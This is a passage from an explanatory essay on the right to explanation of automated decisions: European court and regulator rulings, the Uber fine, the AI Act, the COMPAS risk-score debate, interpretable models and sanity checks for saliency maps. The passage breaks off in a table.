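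### Austrian decisions since the judgment

Other Austrian cases have moved faster. Less than two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the credit agencies' trade association that it now expected a high standard of explanation. A general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough, and agencies had to explain the individual's own case. An agency that claimed trade secrecy might have to show the secrets to the authority, and one that failed to give a proper explanation risked a fine.

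In May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to a complaint from December 2018. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025) reports that the agency involved had merged with another company on 29 September 2021. The scoring company in CK's case merged on the same date, so the two were very likely the same company. The agency had denied making automated decisions and claimed that it held no specific scores for the complainant. The court proceedings showed that it had sent companies a score of 2.02 and a "traffic light" score of 2 for the complainant, which stood for very good creditworthiness. The court rejected the agency's claim of trade secrecy because the agency had neither specified its secrets nor submitted them for review, and gave it four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

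In that case the complainant needed the court to disprove the agency's account, because the court had the power to demand documents and kept asking. This supports the CJEU's decision to rely on courts and authorities, although they took six and a half years.

The GDPR also requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions without being asked. In a decision that the privacy organisation noyb (2025) published in September 2025, the Datenschutzbehörde found that a company had broken both this duty and the duty to explain on request. The company had not told a man that it used automated decision-making or how the logic worked, even after he asked in December 2023.

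The Verwaltungsgerichtshof took a narrower view of the right in June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, a check it might make before letting a customer pay by invoice or in instalments. A poor score could lead to an automatic refusal. The lower court thought this possibility was enough and upheld an order requiring the credit agency to explain the score. The agency objected that it shouldn't have to do so merely because it might have contributed to a decision "somehow, somewhere, sometime". The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed and overturned the ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular decision about the man.

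Because of the link to Article 22, someone who suspects an error in her score may have to wait until a company refuses her before she can demand to know how the agency calculated it. Even then, she has to show that the company relied on the score, and the company holds that information. She can ask for a copy of her data at any time, which may be enough to find a wrong address but not an unreasonable scoring rule.

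### General and specific explanations: the Dutch draft

The judgment sets a standard but doesn't specify what an explanation should look like. The Dutch data protection authority tried to address this in draft guidance published on 21 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). The 31-page draft covers the content, timing and presentation of explanations. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) mentions online car-hire applications and loan assessments as examples of where organisations use automated decisions.

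The authority wants organisations to explain both how the system reaches decisions in general and how it reached the specific decision about this person. For the invented phone score, the general explanation would be that the company averages values for age, address history and district, and that the operator accepts a 6. The specific explanation would give CK's own values, which she would need to notice the mistake about her address. She would also need the general explanation to judge whether the rule was fair. Wachter and her colleagues had thought the law required only the general explanation.

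How hard this is depends on the model. The draft places models on a scale from insightful to opaque. A short points score would be near the insightful end and a large neural network near the opaque end. For opaque models, the authority finds that current explanation techniques are not enough on their own.

The CJEU does not accept complexity as an excuse, so an organisation with an opaque model must still explain what the model actually did, and the regulator doubts that SHAP or a similar tool can establish that alone. The organisation could support the tool's output with direct tests, for example by changing one of the applicant's inputs and running the model again. If it still can't say with confidence what drove the decision, the safer course is to use a model it can interpret, or to let a person with real discretion make the decision. The CFPB reached a similar position in the circulars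 it has since withdrawn.

Such guidance shows how a regulator intends to apply the law but doesn't bind the courts, and this guidance was only a draft. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) records that the consultation, directed at public and private organisations, ended on 26 May. In the programme for a workshop that month, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the authority said it would publish the guidance later in the year and cited the spread of language models in workplace software as one reason for concern. There was no sign of a final version by early October 2026.

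### Uber's drivers: explanation and human review

CK was refused a phone contract, but an automated decision can also cost someone their income. Uber blocked drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and some drivers sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber argued that its staff reviewed these cases, so the decisions were not fully automated and the drivers had no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h).

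In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers. It found that in several of the cases Uber had not shown that the human review was much more than symbolic, so those decisions counted as automated and Uber had to explain the logic behind them. The court looked at human review first only because the drivers' right to an explanation depended on it. If the review had been more thorough, the decisions would have fallen outside Article 22, and the drivers might have known even less about why they had lost their accounts.

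A much larger case, against Uber, reached the Dutch authority from France. It began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French data protection authority. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that this was the second-largest fine so far under the GDPR and that Uber would appeal. Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies included human reviews.

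PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) separates two findings against Uber that news reports tend to combine. The first is that Uber broke the general ban on fully automated decisions. Between 2018 and 2022, its systems automatically deactivated drivers' accounts, temporarily or permanently, for suspected fraud or low ratings. The second is that Uber had not adequately informed drivers about these decisions.

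A perfect explanation would have fixed only the second breach. CNIL describes the €825 million fine as a penalty for taking automated decisions about drivers, so the amount doesn't show how heavily a poor explanation is punished. The two breaches are connected in practice, however, because a driver who can appeal to a human being but doesn't know what counted against him can say little in his own defence.

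### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR leaves out many decisions in which a person plays a genuine part. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is meant to cover some of them. It applies to decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk AI system and that have legal or similarly significant effects. If the affected person believes these effects harm her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Annex III lists the systems concerned, including those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that companies use to monitor or dismiss workers. The right does not extend to listed systems that control critical infrastructure, such as the water supply.

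Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it would add little in a case like CK's. It would help an applicant whose loan officer treated the score as one factor among several. She could ask the bank what part the score played, which Article 15(1)(h) covers only if the score largely determined the decision. But the bank would have to describe only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is debatable whether this includes how the model produced the score, and a bank that bought the model may not know how it did so.

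It is hard to say whether Article 86 applies yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, which still appears in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium. The EU has since passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new date for systems in Annex III as December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the change as a new application date for those systems generally, which might seem to include Article 86.

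However, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, by another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have kept its original date and applied since 2 August 2026.

A deployer could still object that Section 1 contains Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk. If Article 6 doesn't apply until 2 December 2027, arguably no system is legally high-risk before then, and Article 86 has nothing to apply to. The applicant could reply that Article 86 identifies its systems by referring to Annex III, which is already published. Until a court settles this, she has a reasonable case under Article 86 but can't be sure of an answer before December 2027. Her rights under the GDPR don't depend on any of these dates.

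In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate package of amendments that would change Article 22 of the GDPR. A company could then treat a fully automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make automatic credit checks easier for an operator to defend, but would not in itself remove the duty to explain them. The Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, predicted in its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) that the EU's Council and Parliament would negotiate over the package for at least two to three years, because it goes well beyond technical corrections. If that is right, the present Article 22 will remain in force until at least the end of 2027.

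## A risk score for defendants: the case for models that need no separate explanation

European law requires a company to explain the procedure it actually applied, and the Dutch regulator doubts that current techniques can identify that procedure for an opaque model. Rudin would avoid the problem by not using opaque models for important decisions. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

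COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 using their answers to a questionnaire and facts from criminal records. Its owner, Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". *Machine Bias*, the 2016 article by the news organisation ProPublica that started the public argument about COMPAS, reports that the score comes from 137 questions, none about race. Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of the formula but kept the calculations secret.

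### How ProPublica looked for the effect of race

ProPublica couldn't read the formula, so it studied the scores, using a method described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people scored before trial, because the county uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release at that stage. They then matched these people with their later criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

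They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, to 6,172 defendants. It estimated the probability $p$ that COMPAS had given someone a medium or high score:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-1.526+0.477\,(\text{Black})+0.269\,(\text{number of priors})+1.308\,(\text{under 25})+\dots$$

The remaining terms cover other races, sex, being over 45, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended.

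For a man between 25 and 45 with a felony charge and no prior offences, who did not reoffend, the formula gives a 17.9 per cent chance of a medium or high score if he is white and 25.9 per cent if he is Black. The chance for the Black defendant is 45 per cent higher, which is the figure ProPublica reported, but the gap varies with the defendant. If the same man had five priors, the chances would be 45.5 per cent if he were white and 57.3 per cent if he were Black, which is only 26 per cent higher.

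ProPublica wrote that its test had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, reoffending, age and sex.

### Matching the scores without describing the formula

Rudin objects that ProPublica built an explanation model and mistook it for a description of COMPAS. In the Broward data, race is correlated with age and criminal history. A formula that used only age and criminal history would therefore give Black defendants higher scores on average, and a regression that included race could reproduce those scores quite well. The postcode model in the first section worked the same way.

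In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to recover part of the real formula. Northpointe's guide for practitioners described the raw score, before conversion to the 1-to-10 scale, as a weighted sum in which only a higher age and a higher age at first arrest lower the result. People with no earlier record should therefore have the lowest scores for their age, and plotting those scores against age should show how much age contributes. According to the guide, the plot should be a straight line, but Rudin and her colleagues found that the lowest scores fell by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year from then until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

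They subtracted this age term from everyone's score and used several machine-learning methods to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. Including race barely improved the predictions; with boosted decision trees, for example, the typical error fell only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS probably depends only weakly on race, if at all, after accounting for age and criminal history.

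They also said that ProPublica had wrongly assumed a linear effect of age. The published regression actually put age into three bands, but this causes a similar problem. In the reconstruction by Rudin and colleagues, the age term falls by 0.82 points between 25 and 45, more than half its total fall between 20 and 60, yet ProPublica's regression treats everyone in that range as the same age. If the Black defendants in the middle band were younger than the white ones, the regression would attribute part of the effect of age to race.

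The reconstruction has a large gap because Rudin and her colleagues had none of the answers to the 22 questions about work, education and drug use that feed into the general score. They thought those answers were probably closely linked to race. A score can leave out race and still rely on questions such as how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage. They point out that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their hypotheses.

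### ProPublica's defence and the error rates

In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters say they were looking for a possible relationship between race and high scores, and found a gap that the other factors couldn't explain. Apart from the problem with age, this is a reasonable description of the scores, and a more modest claim than having isolated the effect of race.

ProPublica's best-known finding doesn't depend on the regression at all, because anyone can reach it by counting.

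| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, scored medium or high | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, scored low | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| Scored medium or high | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, reoffended | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score, and three times as likely to have a high score. These counts need some caution because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important problem in how ProPublica put together its two-year datasets.

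The company, equivant, replied in its *Response to ProPublica* that the regressions were misspecified and that ProPublica had misused the error measures. It could also point to the last row of the table, where a medium or high score means roughly the same for both groups. That is compatible with ProPublica's finding, because a score that is equally reliable for two groups tends to produce more false alarms in the group that reoffends more. In these data, 51 per cent of Black defendants reoffended, against 39 per cent of white defendants. Rudin and colleagues found that a score based on age alone was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

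The error rates show whom the mistakes affect, but not how the software calculates the score. They still matter a great deal to a defendant who would not have reoffended. A commentator quoted by ProPublica said that a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

### Three rules in place of a questionnaire

Rudin argues that courts never needed a secret score in the first place. Her evidence is a list of three rules that a machine-learning algorithm called CORELS found in the Broward data:

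1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\,[f(x_i)\neq y_i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f).$$

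The first part is the share of the $n$ people in the training data whom the list misclassifies, and the size is the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try one by one, but CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

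Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of both kinds of error. In ProPublica's table for all defendants, COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time if we read a medium or high score as predicting an arrest, so the list should be right about as often. Neither is impressive, since predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

In a similar comparison, published in *Science Advances* in 2018, a two-question scale predicted about as well as COMPAS. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objects that the researchers probably developed and tested the scale on the same sample, which would exaggerate its accuracy. It also cites the near-equal result as confirmation that COMPAS works. COMPAS may work, but a court has little reason to buy it if two questions predict about as well.

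A readable rule can still be a bad one. The list predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no criminal record, and many people would think it wrong to detain him on that basis. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), a reply to their critics, Rudin, Wang and Coker say they don't recommend using the list. They value it because people can see what it computes and object.

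### Typing errors

A long questionnaire also gives staff more chances to make a mistake. Rudin supposes that COMPAS needs more than 130 entries and that one entry in a hundred is wrong. She concludes that more than half of all questionnaires would contain an error. If errors are independent, the chance that a questionnaire with $n$ entries contains at least one error is $1-0.99^n$, or 73 per cent for 130 entries.

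Equivant objects that most of the 137 questions assess what help a defendant needs, and that the risk score has "six inputs only". In their 2020 reply, Rudin and colleagues accept that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of the questions.

| Entries that affect the result | Number | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole questionnaire, as Rudin assumed | 130 | 73% |
| Questions behind the violence score | 26 | 23% |
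| Equivant's count | 6 | 6% |
| Three-rule list | 3 | 3% |

Equivant's six may include subscales that each combine several answers, in which case 26 is probably closer. A wrong entry also may not change the score enough to affect a decision. Rudin's figure is therefore much too high as an estimate of wrong scores, although a shorter form would still produce fewer.

A prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez was refused parole after an error on his COMPAS form. He noticed only afterwards which answer was wrong, and he couldn't show that it had changed his score because he didn't have the formula. With a published points score, he could have worked out the correct result himself.

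### Secrecy or complexity

Rodríguez needed to see the COMPAS formula more than he needed a simpler one. Rudin herself writes that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if Northpointe published it. Experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and it is a black box only because Northpointe keeps it secret.

This weakens COMPAS as an example. ProPublica had to fit a regression because it couldn't see the formula, and publishing the formula would have settled the argument about race without any change to the model. But if a lender uses hundreds of decision trees, applicants couldn't follow the model even if the lender published every tree.

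Northpointe denied that the score was secret in the relevant sense, arguing that every agency that uses COMPAS has full access to its variables and logic. Rudin and colleagues reply that an agency's access does not give the defendant access. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a report giving a sentencing judge a COMPAS score must warn that the company has withheld how it weighs the factors. By 2020 Northpointe was trying to patent the model, and a patent would make it public.

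Even the equation in Northpointe's official guide misled anyone who relied on it. Northpointe said that the equation was an informal description and that the guide was no place to discuss transformations of the variables. Rudin and colleagues infer that the company probably did transform age, as they had guessed.

### Testing the case against post hoc explanation

Rudin's wider argument concerns models that really are too complicated to follow. It starts from the claim, described in the first section, that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself and could replace it. This holds for an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. It doesn't follow that every explanation is false, because an explanation can be true and leave a lot out. The counterfactual "with an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan" covers only one applicant, but it can be exactly right.

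Rudin's warning about explanations that agree with the model 90 per cent of the time is partly answerable too. The lender has both the original model and the one used to explain it, so it can compare their outputs and find the one applicant in ten for whom they differ. It could then withhold the explanation from that person, or get a better one. The other nine are a harder problem, because the explanation may match the model's output but give the wrong reasons for it. Rudin considers this the more serious danger, and comparing outputs can't detect it.

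Rudin also complains that many explanations leave out how the model uses the information. She shows two nearly identical heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a flute. The omission is real, but it isn't confined to post hoc methods. An American lender's refusal letter can leave out the same thing even if the lender uses a simple scorecard, though someone who wants to know how the scorecard uses the information can look it up.

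Adding an explanation model to a black box also creates extra work, because a strange explanation could come from a fault in either model. However, the second model can save more work than it creates. LIME revealed that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", which the accuracy figure had not shown. Rudin discusses a network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable", printed on images from one type of machine, and she accepts that even a black box with an explanation would have revealed this. Her argument is much stronger against using explanations to justify decisions than against using them to look for faults.

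Finally, a judge often has to combine the score with facts that aren't in the database. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and one man in the Broward data who was charged with kidnapping had the lowest possible score because he had no prior offences. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about this omission. A list of the inputs would show it to them, but to decide how far to adjust the score, they would also need to know how much each input had contributed.

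### Explanations as idealised models

Some philosophers think Rudin asks for the wrong kind of accuracy. Will Fleisher, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), compares post hoc explanations to idealised models in science. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. Both assumptions are false, yet the law helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside. On this view, a simple model of a black box can give people real understanding of it, even though the two work differently inside.

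In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Andrés Páez argues that explanations of many machine-learning models can't be strictly true, and that researchers should ask what helps particular people to understand a model.

The comparison with science is a good answer to the claim that an approximation can't explain anything. It also suggests testing whether a simplification leaves out only what doesn't matter to the question. The size of the molecules makes little difference to the pressure of a thin gas, and physicists know roughly when it starts to matter. By contrast, a regression that puts race in place of age gives the wrong cause, and a defendant who relied on it would challenge the wrong thing.

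An applicant who receives LIME's coefficients usually doesn't know where the approximation is inaccurate, but a developer can find out by running more cases. The philosophical defence therefore works better for developers, and perhaps for regulators who want to know how a model behaves in general, than for someone contesting one decision.

The disagreement is partly about words. Rudin would accept many of these methods if people called their results "summaries of predictions" or "trends". As a summary, "Black defendants tend to get higher scores than white defendants with similar records" could be a good finding.

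### What readable models cost in accuracy

If readable models were always as accurate as black boxes, there would be little reason to approximate a black box with a simpler model. Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and limits her main claim to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin and Carlson go further in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), saying one can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model, even in place of a deep neural network.

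Rudin draws on her own projects. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team could read the models, which helped them find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but an interpretable model performed just as well and won a prize.

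*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, September 2026) compared four kinds of black box with simpler models on public datasets and found that the simpler models performed slightly worse. For yes-or-no outcomes, the study used AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

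| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 |
| Predictor built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Predictor built from LIME | 0.845 |

The additive model has a curve for each input and adds up the values read from the curves, so a person can see what each input contributes. Out of 1,000 pairs of cases, it would put about 900 in the right order and the black box about 917. Whether that difference of 17 pairs justifies using an opaque model depends on the decision. It could easily matter in screening for a dangerous disease.

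Selbæk and Hammer built a predictor from SHAP by calculating SHAP values for many cases and averaging them into a curve for each input. They predicted new cases by adding up the values read from these curves, without fitting the curves to the outcomes. If SHAP had described the black box completely, this predictor would have performed as well as the black box. Instead, it performed slightly worse than the additive model.

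Most of what was missing was interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Rules A and B in the first section differ in this way, and a sum of separate curves can't show that an applicant must fix both faults. Selbæk and Hammer point out that explaining a complex model through such curves loses the same information as using an additive model from the start. The black box still uses the interactions to predict, but the reader of the explanation doesn't see them. The additive model would have been at least as informative for them, and the explanation would have been the actual calculation.

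The results may understate or overstate the black-box models' lead. The black-box figure is an average over four types of model, so the best one for each dataset would probably have a larger lead. But additive models aren't the only readable ones, and a rule list can express an interaction such as "aged 21 to 23 and two or three priors". The datasets with yes-or-no outcomes covered subjects such as spam, wine quality and medical diagnosis, but none was about lending or crime.

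### The Rashomon set

Rudin has a general reason to expect that accurate readable models exist. It concerns what she calls the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a given dataset, this is the set of all models whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

$$R_\varepsilon=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ L(f)\leq L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}.$$

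Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of models we consider, $L$ measures the error, $f^*$ is the best model and $\varepsilon$ is the extra error we are willing to accept. Data are limited and human behaviour is hard to predict, so very different models often do about equally well. Rudin argues that if the set of models within $\varepsilon$ of the best is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one.

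This claim is only probable, because a large set may contain no readable model. Finding a simple member can also be computationally hard. Rudin presents the idea as a theory that would explain why interpretable models are so often accurate, and it gives developers a good reason to look for one before settling for a black box. In Selbæk and Hammer's comparison, the additive model belongs to the set if we accept a loss of 0.02 in AUC, but not if we accept only 0.01.

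The same idea explains why the argument about race was so hard to settle. Many models can reproduce the COMPAS scores about equally well, and some of them use race while others don't. In an analysis that Rudin and colleagues cite, Fisher and others searched these models for the ones that depended on race the most and the least. Neither ProPublica nor Rudin and her colleagues can establish whether COMPAS itself used race by finding one model that reproduces its scores.

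Readable models can also disagree about the same defendant. In their 2020 reply, Rudin and colleagues give the rule list with slightly different ages, 19 to 20 in the first rule and 21 to 22 in the second. The earlier list predicts arrest for a 23-year-old with two prior offences, and the later one predicts no arrest. He can see exactly how each list reached its prediction, but not why a court should use the earlier list when the later one, presumably about as accurate, would have favoured him.

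### Making developers look for a readable model

Rudin suggests two rules governments could adopt. The stricter one would forbid using a black box for an important decision whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are.

The milder rule seems to fit the evidence better. If a developer could show that a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and a readable model had 0.900, the strict rule would allow the black box because the two are not equal. Under the milder rule, the developer would have to publish both figures, and a court or regulator could decide whether the difference justified using a model that nobody can follow. Someone would still have to check that the developer had made a serious attempt at the readable model.

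Neither rule helps much when no readable model can do the task. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees with Rudin's criticism of post hoc methods but thinks language models have made her remedy outdated in many fields. An office that uses a language model to read letters and medical reports can't replace it with a decision tree.

Leonelli proposes dividing the work between a language model and a Bayesian network, an explicit diagram of how facts affect one another's probabilities. For a benefit claim, the language model would extract facts such as income and employment status, and the network would be used to derive a conclusion from them. The claimant could then challenge a particular step. This keeps Rudin's principle for the part of the process where the office applies its rules. But Leonelli acknowledges that turning ordinary language into the network's categories is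 an unsolved problem. If the language model misreads someone's employment status, the conclusion will rest on that error, even though the network's steps are visible.

Courts that want to predict reoffending from age and prior arrests don't face this difficulty, because they already have these facts as numbers. A short list of rules can use them to predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS does.

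## Saliency maps: can developers find faults with them?

A short list of rules can handle ages and arrest counts, but nobody could write a readable rule about the thousands of pixels an image model takes in. To check whether such a model relies on the right parts of an image, developers often use saliency maps, which mark the parts to which the output is most sensitive.

### A tag on photographs of horses

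Around 1900 a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, but he was getting the answers by watching his master. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes image classifiers that succeed in a similar way. One recognised objects in PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs used in a research competition. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag in the lower left corner. Heat maps showed that the classifier was using the tag to recognise horses, and when the researchers removed the tag, it failed to recognise them.

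The photographs came from the website Flickr, where pictures of horses very often carried such a tag, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The test photographs had the same tags, so the classifier's accuracy on them did not reveal the problem. A developer could have spotted it from the heat map of a single test image.

A developer who checks saliency maps one at a time can find a fault only if she looks at an image that reveals it. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore designed SpRAy, a procedure that makes maps for a whole dataset, groups similar ones together and picks out groups for a person to inspect. A group of maps for horse images that were all bright in the same corner would be easy to notice.

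*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) repeated the experiment with a different kind of model, which learned to treat horses as anomalies among ordinary pictures. The model's heat maps also highlighted the tags. It gave high scores to bars, grids and fences as well, presumably because people often photograph horses near fences.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

The horse photographs show that a map can reveal a real fault. But a map might look convincing without depending on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

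A network's weights hold everything it learns in training. The first test starts with a trained network and a map for one image. The researchers replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, make a new map for the same image and compare it with the original. They then randomise the next layer down and continue until no trained weights remain. With Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, this took 17 stages.

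A fully randomised network has learned nothing about birds, so if its map of a bird looks almost the same as the trained network's map, the map can't be describing what the trained network learned. The explanation should change when the weights do. For the simple model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so new weights always produce a new explanation.

In the second test, the researchers shuffle the labels of the training images and train the same kind of network on them. The network can reach more than 95 per cent accuracy on these images by memorising them, but it does no better than chance on new ones. A map that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels can't reflect the real relationship between images and labels.

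| Method | How it makes the map | Result with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the class score for each pixel | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of the patterns in the network's last convolutional layer | Changed substantially |
| Guided BackProp | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Barely changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided BackProp | Barely changed |
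| Integrated Gradients | Gradients added up over faint to full versions of the image, then multiplied by the image | Outline remained, but positive and negative values were scrambled |

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps also changed when the network was trained on random labels. The Guided BackProp map changed somewhat, but it still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

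The Guided BackProp maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance using the example of a network with a single layer of filters. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the filter's nearby units are active. The same units are active throughout a smooth area, so the gradient is constant there. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, so the gradient changes too, even if the filter is random.

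Integrated Gradients keeps the outline for a simpler reason: it multiplies by the input picture. If we multiply a picture of a bird by random numbers, we get a noisy picture of a bird. This can easily mislead a developer, because she hopes to see the bird's outline.

Rudin's maps for "husky" and "flute", which looked nearly identical, show a different weakness. A map can depend on the weights and still be the same for every label. Such a map doesn't explain why the network chose one label over another. Rudin complains that researchers usually show maps only for the correct label, which hides the problem. A developer can check for it by also making a map for a wrong label.

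### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result depends on the images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network's map may highlight it just as a trained network's map should. The similarity then comes from the task, and the method may be sound.

To test this, they put two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group, here the espresso. Guided BackProp and the plain gradient highlighted both pictures for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. So Guided BackProp, which had failed the original test, passed this one, and its map was also correct.

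Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test measures change. Adebayo and colleagues used several measures, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares corresponding patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps. The index multiplies a term for how close the patches' average values are by a term for how far their patterns match:

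$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+k}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+k}.$$

Here $\mathrm{var}$ is the variance within a patch, $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance of the two patches, and $k$ is a constant. If a method produces pure noise, the covariance is about zero, so this fraction and the whole index are tiny. The maps then count as very different, so the method passes with an excellent score although it explains nothing. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly account for their good results.

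Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, it can't affect the output whatever the top layers do, so a faithful map should leave it dark before and after the randomisation. They compared the methods by covering the regions each map ranked highest and measuring how the output changed. Guided BackProp did substantially better than the plain gradient on this test.

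The point about intact lower layers is convincing for the early stages, but it doesn't explain why Guided BackProp barely changed even when every weight was random. Yona and Greenfeld's argument might. They don't dispute that a map must depend on the model, but they think the test may be too easy to pass to tell good methods apart. Adebayo and colleagues had presented the test as a step towards better evaluation rather than a verdict on existing methods.

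Researchers still use the test in 2026, but more carefully. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test only as a complement to others. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the result depended on the measure. After full randomisation, the method's map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which looks like a failure. But the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, which looks like a pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that passing is necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for a particular job.

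### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

Researchers can compare a saliency map of an X-ray with the location of the disease. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) did this for eight methods, using chest X-rays of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pneumonia. It scored each map by the area under its precision-recall curve. A perfect score of 1 means the map picks out all the diseased pixels and no others.

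| Source of the marking | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
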